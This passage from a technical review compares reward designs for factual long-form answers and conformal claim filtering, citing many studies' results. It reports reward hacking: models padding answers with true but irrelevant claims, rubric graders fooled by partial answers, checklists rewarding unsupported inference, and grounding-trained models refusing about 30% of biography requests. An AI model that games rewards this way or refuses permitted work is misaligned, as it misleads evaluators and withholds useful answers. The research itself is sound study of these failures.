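The trained model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact but only 47.1% on Factory-Hard, the most difficult set of prompts. On Factory-Hard, its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. Some of the added claims may be facts that the original model could have stated correctly but left out, but the low win rate suggests that others were easy statements only loosely related to the question.

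### The conflict moves to helpfulness

To find out what each part of the reward does, the researchers repeated the online training with different combinations.

| What the reward includes | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
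| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not produce the very short answers the researchers had feared. The model became more precise and more detailed than the original, but less helpful. Adding the reward for detail raised both measures again, to 74.5% precision and 38.3 supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%, a conflict that claim counts alone would not show.

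The researchers found that these answers included general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The claim counts fit this explanation. Compared with the model rewarded for precision alone, the model rewarded for precision and detail made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the net additional claims were supported, compared with about 70% of all the claims made by the model rewarded for precision alone. A model that had added more specific facts about the subject would probably have made more mistakes.

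Adding the judge to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one, but raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. With the judge in place, the familiar trade-off between detail and precision seemed to return. Setting λ to 0.01 added 3.8 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones, so only about two-thirds of the additional claims were supported.

With the weight on the detail reward (λ) at 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, and its precision was still 22 points higher. But its win rate was below 50%, so the judge was no longer enough to prevent padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* considers reward combinations with a win rate above 50% reasonable, and its main model uses the one without a separate detail reward.

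The model rewarded for precision and detail has higher precision and more supported claims than the main model, so its average figures give a higher F1@K at any K. Someone choosing by F1@K would therefore pick it, even though the main model has a much higher win rate.

### When does another claim pay?

Setting λ to 0 does not remove the incentive to write more. As Amatya and colleagues point out, S/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims even if precision stays the same. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 1/2, or 0.50, and an answer with 50 claims scores 50/51, or 0.98. This may partly explain why the reward for precision alone did not lead to one-sentence answers.

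Adding claims raises the score more for short answers than for long ones. At a precision of 70%, going from 10 claims to 20 raises it from 0.64 to 0.67, while going from 40 to 80 raises it from 0.68 to 0.69.

The full reward also implies a break-even probability for each further claim. If the judge's verdict does not change and the logarithm is natural, another claim raises the expected reward when its chance of being supported is greater than

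S/(T + 1) ÷ [1 + λ(T + 2) · log((S + 2)/(S + 1))].

Under the Meta reward, an answer with 28 supported claims out of 40 has a break-even probability of about 0.68 when λ is 0, 0.67 when λ is 0.01, and 0.60 when λ is 0.1. All three are a little below the answer's precision of 0.70. Under F1@64, the break-even probability for the same answer is only 0.27, so training on the Meta reward gives a model much less incentive to guess than training on F1@64 would.

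Padding can still raise the model's score. If the model adds 20 true but irrelevant claims to this answer, S/(T + 1) rises from 0.68 to 0.79. That gain of 0.104 is slightly more than the 0.1 that the judge can award, so the padded answer scores higher even if it loses the comparison. Models trained with the judge mostly did not pad this much. Reinforcement learning can only favour answers that the model writes during training, and answers with 20 irrelevant claims may have been rare. Longer training, or a model better at finding such answers, might produce more of them.

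### How far do the results hold?

No people checked these results, a limitation that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* acknowledges and attributes to the cost of human checking. Training and the final evaluation used different models to extract and check claims, which makes it less likely that the trained model had just learned one checker's quirks. But both followed the VeriScore method, so they may share some of its mistakes. A model that learned which kinds of statement are easiest to confirm on the web would score well in both.

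The win rates have a similar weakness, since judge models often favour longer answers and may miss factual errors. But a preference for more claims cannot explain the main result, because the main model made about 40 claims per answer, fewer than the original's 46, and still won more often. The model with the most claims, about 61 per answer, lost more often than it won.

The original model was also small and inaccurate, with more than half of its claims unsupported. A model that starts with a much lower error rate has fewer false claims to remove, so training might make it leave out more correct information for each error avoided.

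Two groups have tried the same reward on their own models. Amatya and colleagues also started with Llama-3.1-8B but found much smaller gains than the published ones. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual questions. The number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. However, their run used a tenth as many training steps as the published one and updated a small add-on module instead of the whole model. The reward hardly changed during training. This result shows that a short run with a small add-on module is not enough to reproduce the published gains, but it does not refute them.

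In the same study, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. Not all of these are due to the reward, because the untrained model also made irrelevant claims.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the Meta reward as a baseline for its own method. It reports VeriScore's combined score, F1@K, averaged over five sets of prompts. Training with the reward raised the score from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but lowered it by about half a point for the two smaller Qwen3 models. The largest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the Meta researchers had used. Unlike the Llama model, the Qwen3 models already reasoned before answering by default, which may have left less room for improvement.

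### Rewarding only flawless answers

A stricter alternative gives an answer full credit if the checker finds no errors and no credit otherwise. This should favour short answers, because adding a claim can't make an answer more likely to be free of errors, and it makes it less likely unless the claim is certain to pass the check (a break-even probability of 100%).

Yet two experiments with such rewards had quite different effects on detail. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward, which reduced its hallucination rate in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8% and hardly changed the number of correct claims per answer. Training the same model with a VeriScore reward lowered the rate to 51.7%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward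 and by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward.

Several features of Chen and colleagues' training may have helped keep the answers detailed. The checker withheld the reward only if it found that retrieved documents contradicted the answer, so true but obscure claims could pass, as could false claims that the documents did not mention. Song and colleagues found that search results leave many more claims unsettled than they contradict, so this rule penalizes far fewer claims than one that requires support for each claim. Chen and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, and they stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

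The comparison with the VeriScore reward is weak evidence about the full Meta reward. Chen and colleagues describe no judge in that baseline, so it probably resembles the version that the Meta researchers trained on precision alone, which also became less helpful. Luo and colleagues tested both the all-or-nothing reward and the full Meta reward on four models, and the combined scores differed by less than one point on each. They did not repeat the AlpacaEval comparison.

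In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) required every claim in an answer to be supported by reference material and used no penalty for drifting from the original model. The answers became much shorter after training. The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

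| Test | Correct claims, share | All claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |

On biographies, where the model had been wrong most of the time, training removed about ten false claims per answer without reducing the correct information. On LongFact, where it had been right about 90% of the time, each answer lost about six correct claims and two false ones. Wang and colleagues' second model, MiMo-7B, also lost about a quarter of its correct claims on LongFact. These results support the concern that training an already accurate model for precision removes mostly true statements.

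The trained Qwen3 model also refused about 30% of the biography requests. Wang and colleagues count a refusal as fully correct, so refusals account for most of the increase they report in fully correct responses to these requests, from 5.0% to 44.2%.

MiMo-7B became more cautious before it became more accurate. On TriviaQA, a set of short questions, its hallucination rate fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely moved. Accuracy rose only after the hallucination rate had levelled off. The caution also depended on instructions in the prompt. In a separate test, half of the training prompts told the model to admit when it did not know something. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model no longer identified any unanswerable questions.

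### Attempts to restore lost detail

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop the answers from shrinking. Their standard reward already included a penalty for answers that a judge found uninformative, ranging from zero for a rich, comprehensive answer to 0.2 points for one that met the request but added nothing. The results in the table come from training with this penalty, so it was not enough to preserve detail.

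They then rewarded answers that a judge considered more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suggest that the original answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the judge was not following its instruction to ignore accuracy.

Finally, they rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original had made. Answers became longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy of the three on every long-answer test. The reward counted all claims, true or false. An all-or-nothing accuracy score makes this worse, because after the first error in an answer, further errors don't lower the score, while each added claim still raises the reward. Counting only supported claims would at least have avoided rewarding false ones.

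Luo and colleagues use VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning and label it reliable or unreliable, instead of scoring the answer as a whole. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps and add nothing new. The model learns to produce both the labels and the shorter answer. This raised the combined score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8 and that of Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 73.1, more than either reinforcement-learning reward did.

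A further test suggests that the trained model uses the labels. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", its answers became longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

Readers may have lost information despite the gain. The method, which included a further training stage for the smaller models, shortened the Qwen3 models' answers by 56% to 63%. Luo and colleagues measure "helpfulness" only by the recall part of F1@K, so cutting correct claims does not lower this score as long as at least K correct claims remain.

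### Rewarding what the model already knows

Li and colleagues at Baidu argue that a model's answers should include as much of its knowledge as possible and nothing else. Before training begins, their method, KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework), estimates the model's knowledge. The model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and turns the most important supported ones into a checklist of about 11 facts.

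During training, an answer earns credit for covering the checklist and not contradicting it. A second model, trained on supported and refuted claims from the original model's answers, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Smaller terms in the reward favor general quality and discourage very long answers. Scoring required no web search during training and took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with about 11 for VeriScore.

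Li and colleagues compared KLCF with simpler rewards on a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows results on LongFact, with the win rate measured against the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Factual precision | Recall@64 | F1@64 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% | 0.403 | 0.507 | – |
| FActScore | 78.0% | 0.406 | 0.504 | 29.6% |
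| FActScore and number of claims | 75.7% | 0.652 | 0.685 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 78.3% | 0.668 | 0.692 | 79.3% |

Rewarding FActScore alone raised precision by two points, but the judge, GPT-4.1, rated the resulting answers poorly. Adding a reward for the number of claims produced most of KLCF's improvement in recall and nearly the same F1@64. On this test, the checklist's main advantages over a simple count were 2.6 points of precision and 9 points of win rate. The judge had instructions to consider comprehensiveness as well as factuality, so the high win rates partly reflect longer lists of facts.

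The reward weights mattered more when Li and colleagues started from a model that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, that model had a precision of 43.5% and a Recall@32 of 0.661. Rewarding only the estimated truth of its claims raised precision to 72.4% but lowered recall to 0.369. Their preferred mixture, which weighted truth and the checklist equally, reached a precision of 55.2% and a recall of 0.681. The model became more accurate without losing detail, but its precision rose less than half as much as it did with the truth-only reward.

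On LongFact, the same mixture raised precision only from 68.5% to 70.4%, yet it won 94.6% of comparisons with the original. Most of that preference must come from something other than a lower hallucination rate, such as the rise in recall from 0.614 to 0.776.

KLCF cannot teach a model new facts, a limit that Li and colleagues present as deliberate. The checklist comes from the model's eight answers, so it also leaves out any fact that none of them mentioned, however important it is to the question.

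## Does a checklist for each question reduce the conflict?

Unlike the KLCF checklists of Li and colleagues, checklists written by stronger models can include important facts that the trained model would leave out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), the group whose all-or-nothing reward had shortened Qwen3-4B's answers, tried this next. In *From Refuse to Richness*, they report that such checklists balance accuracy and detail better than a generic reward for detail does, although rewarding coverage still reduces accuracy somewhat.

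### How the checklist works

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list of points that a good answer should cover, using a source text if there is one. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. A point is required if either list marks it as required, and optional otherwise.

If an answer leaves out any required point, its score is

coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered ÷ all required points).

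An answer that covers every required point scores

coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered ÷ all optional points),

or 0.8 if the list has no optional points.

Suppose the checklist for the Panama Canal question has four required points (the failed French attempt, the diseases, Panama's independence and the country that finished the canal) and two optional ones (the building of the locks and the canal's length). Answer B covers the required points and the locks, so it scores 0.9. If it left out Panama's independence, it would score only 0.6, because the locks would no longer count. Answers A and C cover one required point each and score 0.2.

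The second measure, grounding, gives an answer a score of 1 if a judge model finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. The average score is therefore the share of answers in which the judge finds no such sentence.

### Five rewards on two models

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. The training runs for each model differed only in the reward. In the formulas below, G is grounding, C is coverage, F is the number of supported sentences, and J is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), as in the Meta reward.

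| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding | G |
| Generic detail | G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 J |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.5 G + 0.5 C |
| Grounding, checklist and judge | 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 J |
| Checklist | C |

The results are averages over FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and FActScore biographies written with and without the person's Wikipedia article.

| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | DeepSeek: grounding | DeepSeek: coverage |
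|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.364 |
| Grounding | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.496 | 0.223 |
| Generic detail | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.499 | 0.457 |
| Grounding, checklist and judge | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.436 |
| Checklist | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |

The DeepSeek columns show averages of the paper's results for each test, because the paper's main table does not match those results. The main table appears to swap the grounding and generic detail rewards, so it lists 0.496 and 0.223 for generic detail. It also lists 0.382 and 0.461 for the three-part reward.

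Training Qwen with a reward for grounding alone nearly doubled its grounding but cut its coverage by about a quarter. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage but cut grounding by more than half. The two rewards that combined grounding and the checklist each raised both measures above the untrained model's.

The DeepSeek model provides the most informative comparison. The generic detail reward and the combined grounding and checklist reward led to almost the same grounding, but coverage was nearly three times as high with the checklist (about twice as high in the paper's main table). If a given level of accuracy always required giving up the same amount of detail, the two versions should have had similar coverage. The version trained on generic detail could therefore have covered much more without losing grounding. One explanation is that counting supported sentences gives the same credit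 for any true sentence, while a checklist gives credit for the facts needed to answer the question. If so, part of the conflict comes from how the reward measures detail.

### Was the generic reward a fair rival?

The two rewards also give different weight to detail. In the original Meta reward, one false claim in a 40-claim answer lowers the reward by about 0.02. Wang and colleagues replaced factual precision with all-or-nothing grounding, so the same error lowers it by a full point. Going from 10 to 30 supported sentences adds only about 0.10, if the logarithm is natural. In the reward for grounding and checklist, raising coverage from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.30, and a flawless answer gains only 0.50.

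A weak incentive for detail could explain the DeepSeek result by itself. The version trained on generic detail wrote only about nine factual sentences per answer, while the version trained on grounding and the checklist wrote 17. If the sentence count were the problem, the first version should have filled its answers with true but unimportant sentences, and it did not. A cleaner test would give the two measures of detail the same influence on the reward.

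The Qwen results also leave it unclear whether the checklist improved the choice of facts. When the biographies without sources are excluded, the checklist version covered about 15% more than the generic version, but it also wrote about 15% more factual sentences. On DeepSeek, coverage rose faster than the number of sentences, so the checklist probably did improve the choice of facts there.

### Biographies without sources

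The biography test without Wikipedia distorts the Qwen averages. The untrained model scored 0.39 for coverage, but all five trained versions scored below 0.05, including the one trained only for coverage. Almost none of the trained versions' answers were fully supported. Wang and colleagues set the test aside because these small models know too little about the people. That doesn't explain why the untrained Qwen did so much better than every trained version, but a difference in how the researchers tested the untrained model might.

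This test accounts for about 70% of the fall in Qwen's average coverage under the grounding reward. On the other three tests, coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

The checklist worked best when the model had a source document, because it could direct the model to the right part. On FACTS Grounding, the reward that combined grounding with the checklist raised Qwen's grounding from 0.44 to 0.61 and its coverage from 0.60 to 0.72. DeepSeek's grounding rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and its coverage from 0.62 to 0.73. Both measures also rose on biographies when the models had the Wikipedia article. On LongFact, the models had to rely on memory, and a checklist can't supply facts that a model has never learned. Qwen's grounding barely changed there, and DeepSeek's coverage fell from 0.22 to 0.18.

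### How much of the trade-off is answer length?

All-or-nothing grounding scores, like all response-level measures, inherently penalize long answers. If errors are independent and answers are equally long, the error rate per sentence can be estimated from the grounding score and the number of factual sentences per answer. The table gives these estimates for FACTS Grounding.

| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: factual sentences | Qwen: estimated error rate | DeepSeek: estimated error rate |
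|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.44 | 9.5 | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Grounding | 0.81 | 4.6 | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Generic detail | 0.71 | 8.9 | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.61 | 13.8 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Grounding, checklist and judge | 0.58 | 15.4 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Checklist | 0.25 | 28.4 | 4.8% | 3.8% |

By this estimate, Qwen trained on grounding alone was no more accurate per sentence than the versions also trained on the checklist. It had more flawless answers because it wrote less. The version trained on the checklist alone had by far the lowest grounding, yet its sentences were about as reliable. The estimates are rough, since errors may cluster in difficult answers, but Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than grounding or coverage did. The conflict they measured is therefore partly due to longer answers being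 less likely to be flawless.

The reward for grounding and checklist has the same bias. Any flawless answer scores at least 0.5 and any flawed one at most 0.5, so A would score 0.60 and B only 0.45. But it still rewards coverage in a flawed answer, which affects when a model should add a sentence. Suppose the checklist has ten required points and the rest of the answer has probability *q* of being flawless. A sentence that covers one more required point raises the expected reward if its own chance of being supported is greater than

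1 − 0.08/*q*.

The break-even probability is 91% when *q* is 0.9 and 60% when *q* is 0.2. When *q* is below 0.08, even a sentence that is certain to be false raises the reward if the judge accepts it as covering the point. A true sentence that is not on the checklist never raises the reward.

### Tests on other kinds of task

Wang and colleagues also used two tests that differ from the training questions. The first, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives models new material, such as the laws of a fictional country, and sets tasks that require it. Experts wrote the checklists, with about 17 items per task, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets every item. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested when the benchmark was released in February 2026, solving 23.7% of the tasks. The second test uses creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from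 a fixed model.

| Reward (Qwen3-4B) | CL-bench tasks solved | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Grounding | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Generic detail | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Grounding and checklist | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Grounding, checklist and judge | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Checklist | 15.9% | 37.6% |

On the DeepSeek model, the three rewards with a checklist raised the CL-bench score from 6.4% to between 7.5% and 9.5%, while the two without one lowered it to about 2%. The model's creative-writing win rates were all below 6%, too low to conclude much from.

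Wang and colleagues conclude that strict grounding rewards damage other abilities and that coverage training transfers to new tasks. The damage to CL-bench scores is clear on DeepSeek, but the evidence for transfer is weaker. CL-bench rewards complete answers, which is close to what the checklist reward trains. The combined rewards improved Qwen's score by only one point, and Dou and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 1.4 points between runs of the same model. In creative writing, invention is not an error, and the judge may have preferred longer answers.

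### Problems with checklists written by models

Wang and colleagues chose their two list-writing models after a pilot with 75 questions, in which the models' lists covered what several other models wrote. This shows that the lists include what models tend to say, which may differ from what readers need. Results from Liu, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are a reason for concern about this difference, since models did far better on lists drawn from model answers than on lists drawn from human answers.

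The tests also used the same kind of checklist and the same main judging prompt as the training, so coverage may have risen partly because the model adapted to that judge. The two judges in the final tests sometimes gave very different scores. For the untrained Qwen's biographies with the Wikipedia article, coverage was 0.82 under one judge and 0.36 under the other.

A checklist can also reward dishonesty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written checklists on questions that the available evidence cannot answer. In one case, an unsupported inference scores higher than an honest answer. Checklist items about completeness can't replace fact-checking either. In a test from *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded correct and hallucinated medical answers against a general checklist. Most of the difference in scores came from factual accuracy, and little came from relevance or completeness.

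### Other rewards that combine coverage and accuracy

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by a separate group (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), reports the same weakness in rewards for coverage alone. The group classified 12,956 checklist items and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or leaving something out. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical checklists with a fairly reliable grader. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

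When GPT-4o-mini, a weaker grader, graded the training answers, the share (by weight) of newly credited points that three stronger judges all rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The most common mistake was to give credit to an answer that met only part of a point.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same collection of medical checklists but also rewarded the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. A grader matches sentences to checklist points. Each point provides one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally, so four sentences that repeat one point get a quarter each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold the grader sets for that answer. The reward, called FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and the share of correct and necessary sentences.

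| Reward | Coverage | Correct and necessary sentences | Average length (characters) | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The grader used the two added criteria to check whether the whole answer was necessary and factually correct. They barely helped, perhaps because they were only two items on a longer list. With somewhat more weight on coverage, FORK matched the coverage achieved by the coverage-only reward (35.8%), and its share of correct and necessary sentences was nearly twice as high (49.0%). This is stronger evidence than the DeepSeek comparison that a better reward can avoid much of the conflict.

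A higher share does not show how much the hallucination rate fell, because cutting true but unnecessary sentences also raises the share. FORK also treats a useful fact as unnecessary if the checklist omits it, so FORK depends on a good checklist even more than a coverage reward does.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a Chinese medical model, describes a reward that penalizes unsupported claims only once an answer does well on its checklist. The penalty is close to zero below a checklist score of 0.75 and close to full strength above 0.95. The developers phased it in this way to avoid the excessive caution that a fixed penalty caused. Adding the gradual penalty cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations about as much but lowered the HealthBench score far more.

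The gradual penalty can give a more complete answer a lower reward than a less complete one with the same error rate. If 20% of an answer's claims fail the check, the total reward is about 0.79 at a checklist score of 0.80 but only 0.72 at 0.90. This happens only when more than about 8% of claims fail, which was roughly the model's rate without the penalty.

Some tasks naturally limit what an answer should contain. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) trains models to write notes from doctor-patient conversations. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall, the share of reference claims that the note includes. Only the conversation counts as support, so adding a true claim from outside it lowers the reward. *G-CARL* (2026) also uses a harmonic mean of claim precision and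 coverage for explanations of medical reports, but checks the claims against outside medical sources.

Rewards for long research reports often give accuracy less weight. *DR Tulu* (2025) adds a citation reward based on whether the cited sources support each claim. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the checklist score has a weight of 0.70 and citations have 0.15, of which only 0.09 depends on whether the sources support the claims. A model could therefore make up for losing all of its support credit by raising its checklist score by 13 percentage points.

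## How can the balance be chosen and two models compared?

The weights in a reward fix the balance between accuracy and detail during training, before anyone knows whether the reader wants holiday ideas or medical advice. Researchers have developed two ways to set the balance later. One removes doubtful claims from a finished answer, and the other trains a model to follow a precision target in the prompt.

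### Moving along the frontier or shifting it

A model can move along its frontier (its best combinations of low hallucination rate and high detail) or shift it. In the earlier four-batch example, cutting the answer from 40 claims to 20 moves the model along the frontier, because it lowers its hallucination rate only by making fewer claims.

Adding a search tool shifts the frontier. With the tool, the 40-claim answer has twice as many supported claims as the shortened one, at nearly the same hallucination rate.

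One result per model often can't distinguish the two, which is why OpenAI's figures left the cause of gpt-5-main's gain uncertain.

### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, let the user choose how often answers must be free of errors. Their method, conformal factuality, has five steps:

1. People label every claim in a set of sample answers as true or false.
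2. A program gives each claim a confidence score. The most promising score came from having GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim.
3. For each sample answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. This lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. The program ranks these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With *n* sample answers and a permitted failure rate of α, it picks the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
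5. When a new answer arrives, the program deletes the claims that score below the chosen cut-off, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

Suppose there are nine sample answers and the target is 80%. The program picks the eighth-lowest cut-off. A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new question is of the same kind as the sample questions, this unknown cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the ranking, and the chosen cut-off is high enough in eight of them. The argument holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although the filter then deletes more true claims.

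The guarantee applies to whole answers, so a target of 80% means that at least 80% of answers contain no false claim. This is much stricter than 80% factual precision. If each answer has 20 claims and errors are independent, the target requires a hallucination rate of at most about 1.1%.

The target share of error-free answers is also an average over questions and over possible sets of sample answers, so results can be much worse on one topic than on another. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers of each type and repeatedly used half to set the cut-off and half to test it. The share of error-free answers matched the target on average, but varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

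### How much of the answer is left?

The filter raised the share of error-free biographies by GPT-4 from about 25% to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. The share of error-free answers rose by about 15 points both on questions from Google users, where the filter deleted a quarter of the claims, and on maths problems, where it deleted a tenth.

Some of the deleted claims were false, but the loss of detail can still be severe. GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore describes his party, his campaign to unite Bessarabia with Romania and his work as a historian. The filtered version gives only his years of birth and death and calls him a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

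Mohri and Hashimoto also derived a weaker guarantee that requires a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be true, rather than all of them. They found that it brought only small gains.

Two later groups tried to keep more of the answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that with a single cut-off, the failure rate on biographies varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their cut-off depends on features of the question and answer, so it keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. They also trained a program to combine four confidence scores. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

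Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, use scores from three models and set a separate cut-off for each group of questions. Their method, MACI, sorts the claims in an answer from most to least likely to be true, multiplies their estimated probabilities one at a time, and keeps claims until the product would fall below the cut-off. If the probabilities are 99%, 98%, 95% and 90%, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83, so a cut-off of 0.9 keeps three claims. The product suits a guarantee about whole answers because, if errors are independent, it estimates the chance that every claim kept is true.

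The table shows the share of claims that each method kept when Noh and colleagues compared them.

| Method | Biographies, 80% target | Biographies, 90% target | Medical, 80% target | Medical, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 2% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 19% | 11% | 56% | 31% |
| Noh and colleagues | 43% | 25% | 71% | 50% |

The share of claims kept in the first row is far below the half that Mohri and Hashimoto kept in their own test. The two tests used different answers, labels and sample sizes, so their result may not hold elsewhere. Even the best method here deletes three-quarters of the claims in biographies to make 90% of the biographies error-free.

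Another option, proposed by Cherian and colleagues, is to relax the target for difficult questions and tell the user. For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is needed, filtering to a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. Their program chooses a target for each medical question so that about 70% of the claims usually remain, and the resulting targets ranged from 50% to 85%. For biographies, they allowed up to three false claims per answer.

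Noh and colleagues object that a variable target is unsuitable for high-stakes uses. On biographies, the method with a variable target kept about as many claims as MACI did with a fixed 90% target (26% and 28%), but only 72% of its answers were error-free, compared with 90% for MACI. However, a user who sees the lower probability can decide whether to rely on the answer.

All these filters depend on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Fan, Duan and Xu (*IUQ*, 2026) point out that a model can produce the same false story every time it answers, so repetition is weak evidence of truth. Their program turns each claim into short questions, asks the model those questions without showing it the original answer, and checks for contradictions. They measure the scores by AUROC, the chance that a random true claim ranks above a random false one. On biographies by five open models,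 their score averaged 0.89 and Mohri and Hashimoto's averaged 0.71. On LongFact, the averages were 0.74 and 0.65.

A filter can't add correct information to an answer, but a better score lets it keep more true claims at the same error rate, which shifts the frontier for the model and filter together.

### Empty answers and unfamiliar questions

If the filter deletes every claim in an answer, the empty answer counts as error-free. So if a filter exactly meets a target of 80% error-free answers but half of its answers are empty, only 60% of the non-empty answers are error-free.

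*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on models that had received reference documents. It reports the share of answers that are not empty, the share of those that are error-free, and whether the text left after filtering contains enough correct information to answer the question. Strict targets often left little of use.

The guarantee also failed when the sample answers differed from the answers in use. When the researchers set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in maths. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Adding enough such false claims to the sample answers restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

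Two more recent studies apply conformal filters to systems that search several times before answering. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures reliability and the share of the original answer that remains after filtering. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found that stricter targets left fewer non-empty answers, but more of those were fully supported.

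### Training a model to meet a requested precision

Filtering takes extra work for every answer. In February 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed Factuality-Controlled Generation, in which the model itself adjusts its answer to a target in the prompt, such as "80% confident". The 80% is the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, so this target is much easier to meet than an 80% conformal target.

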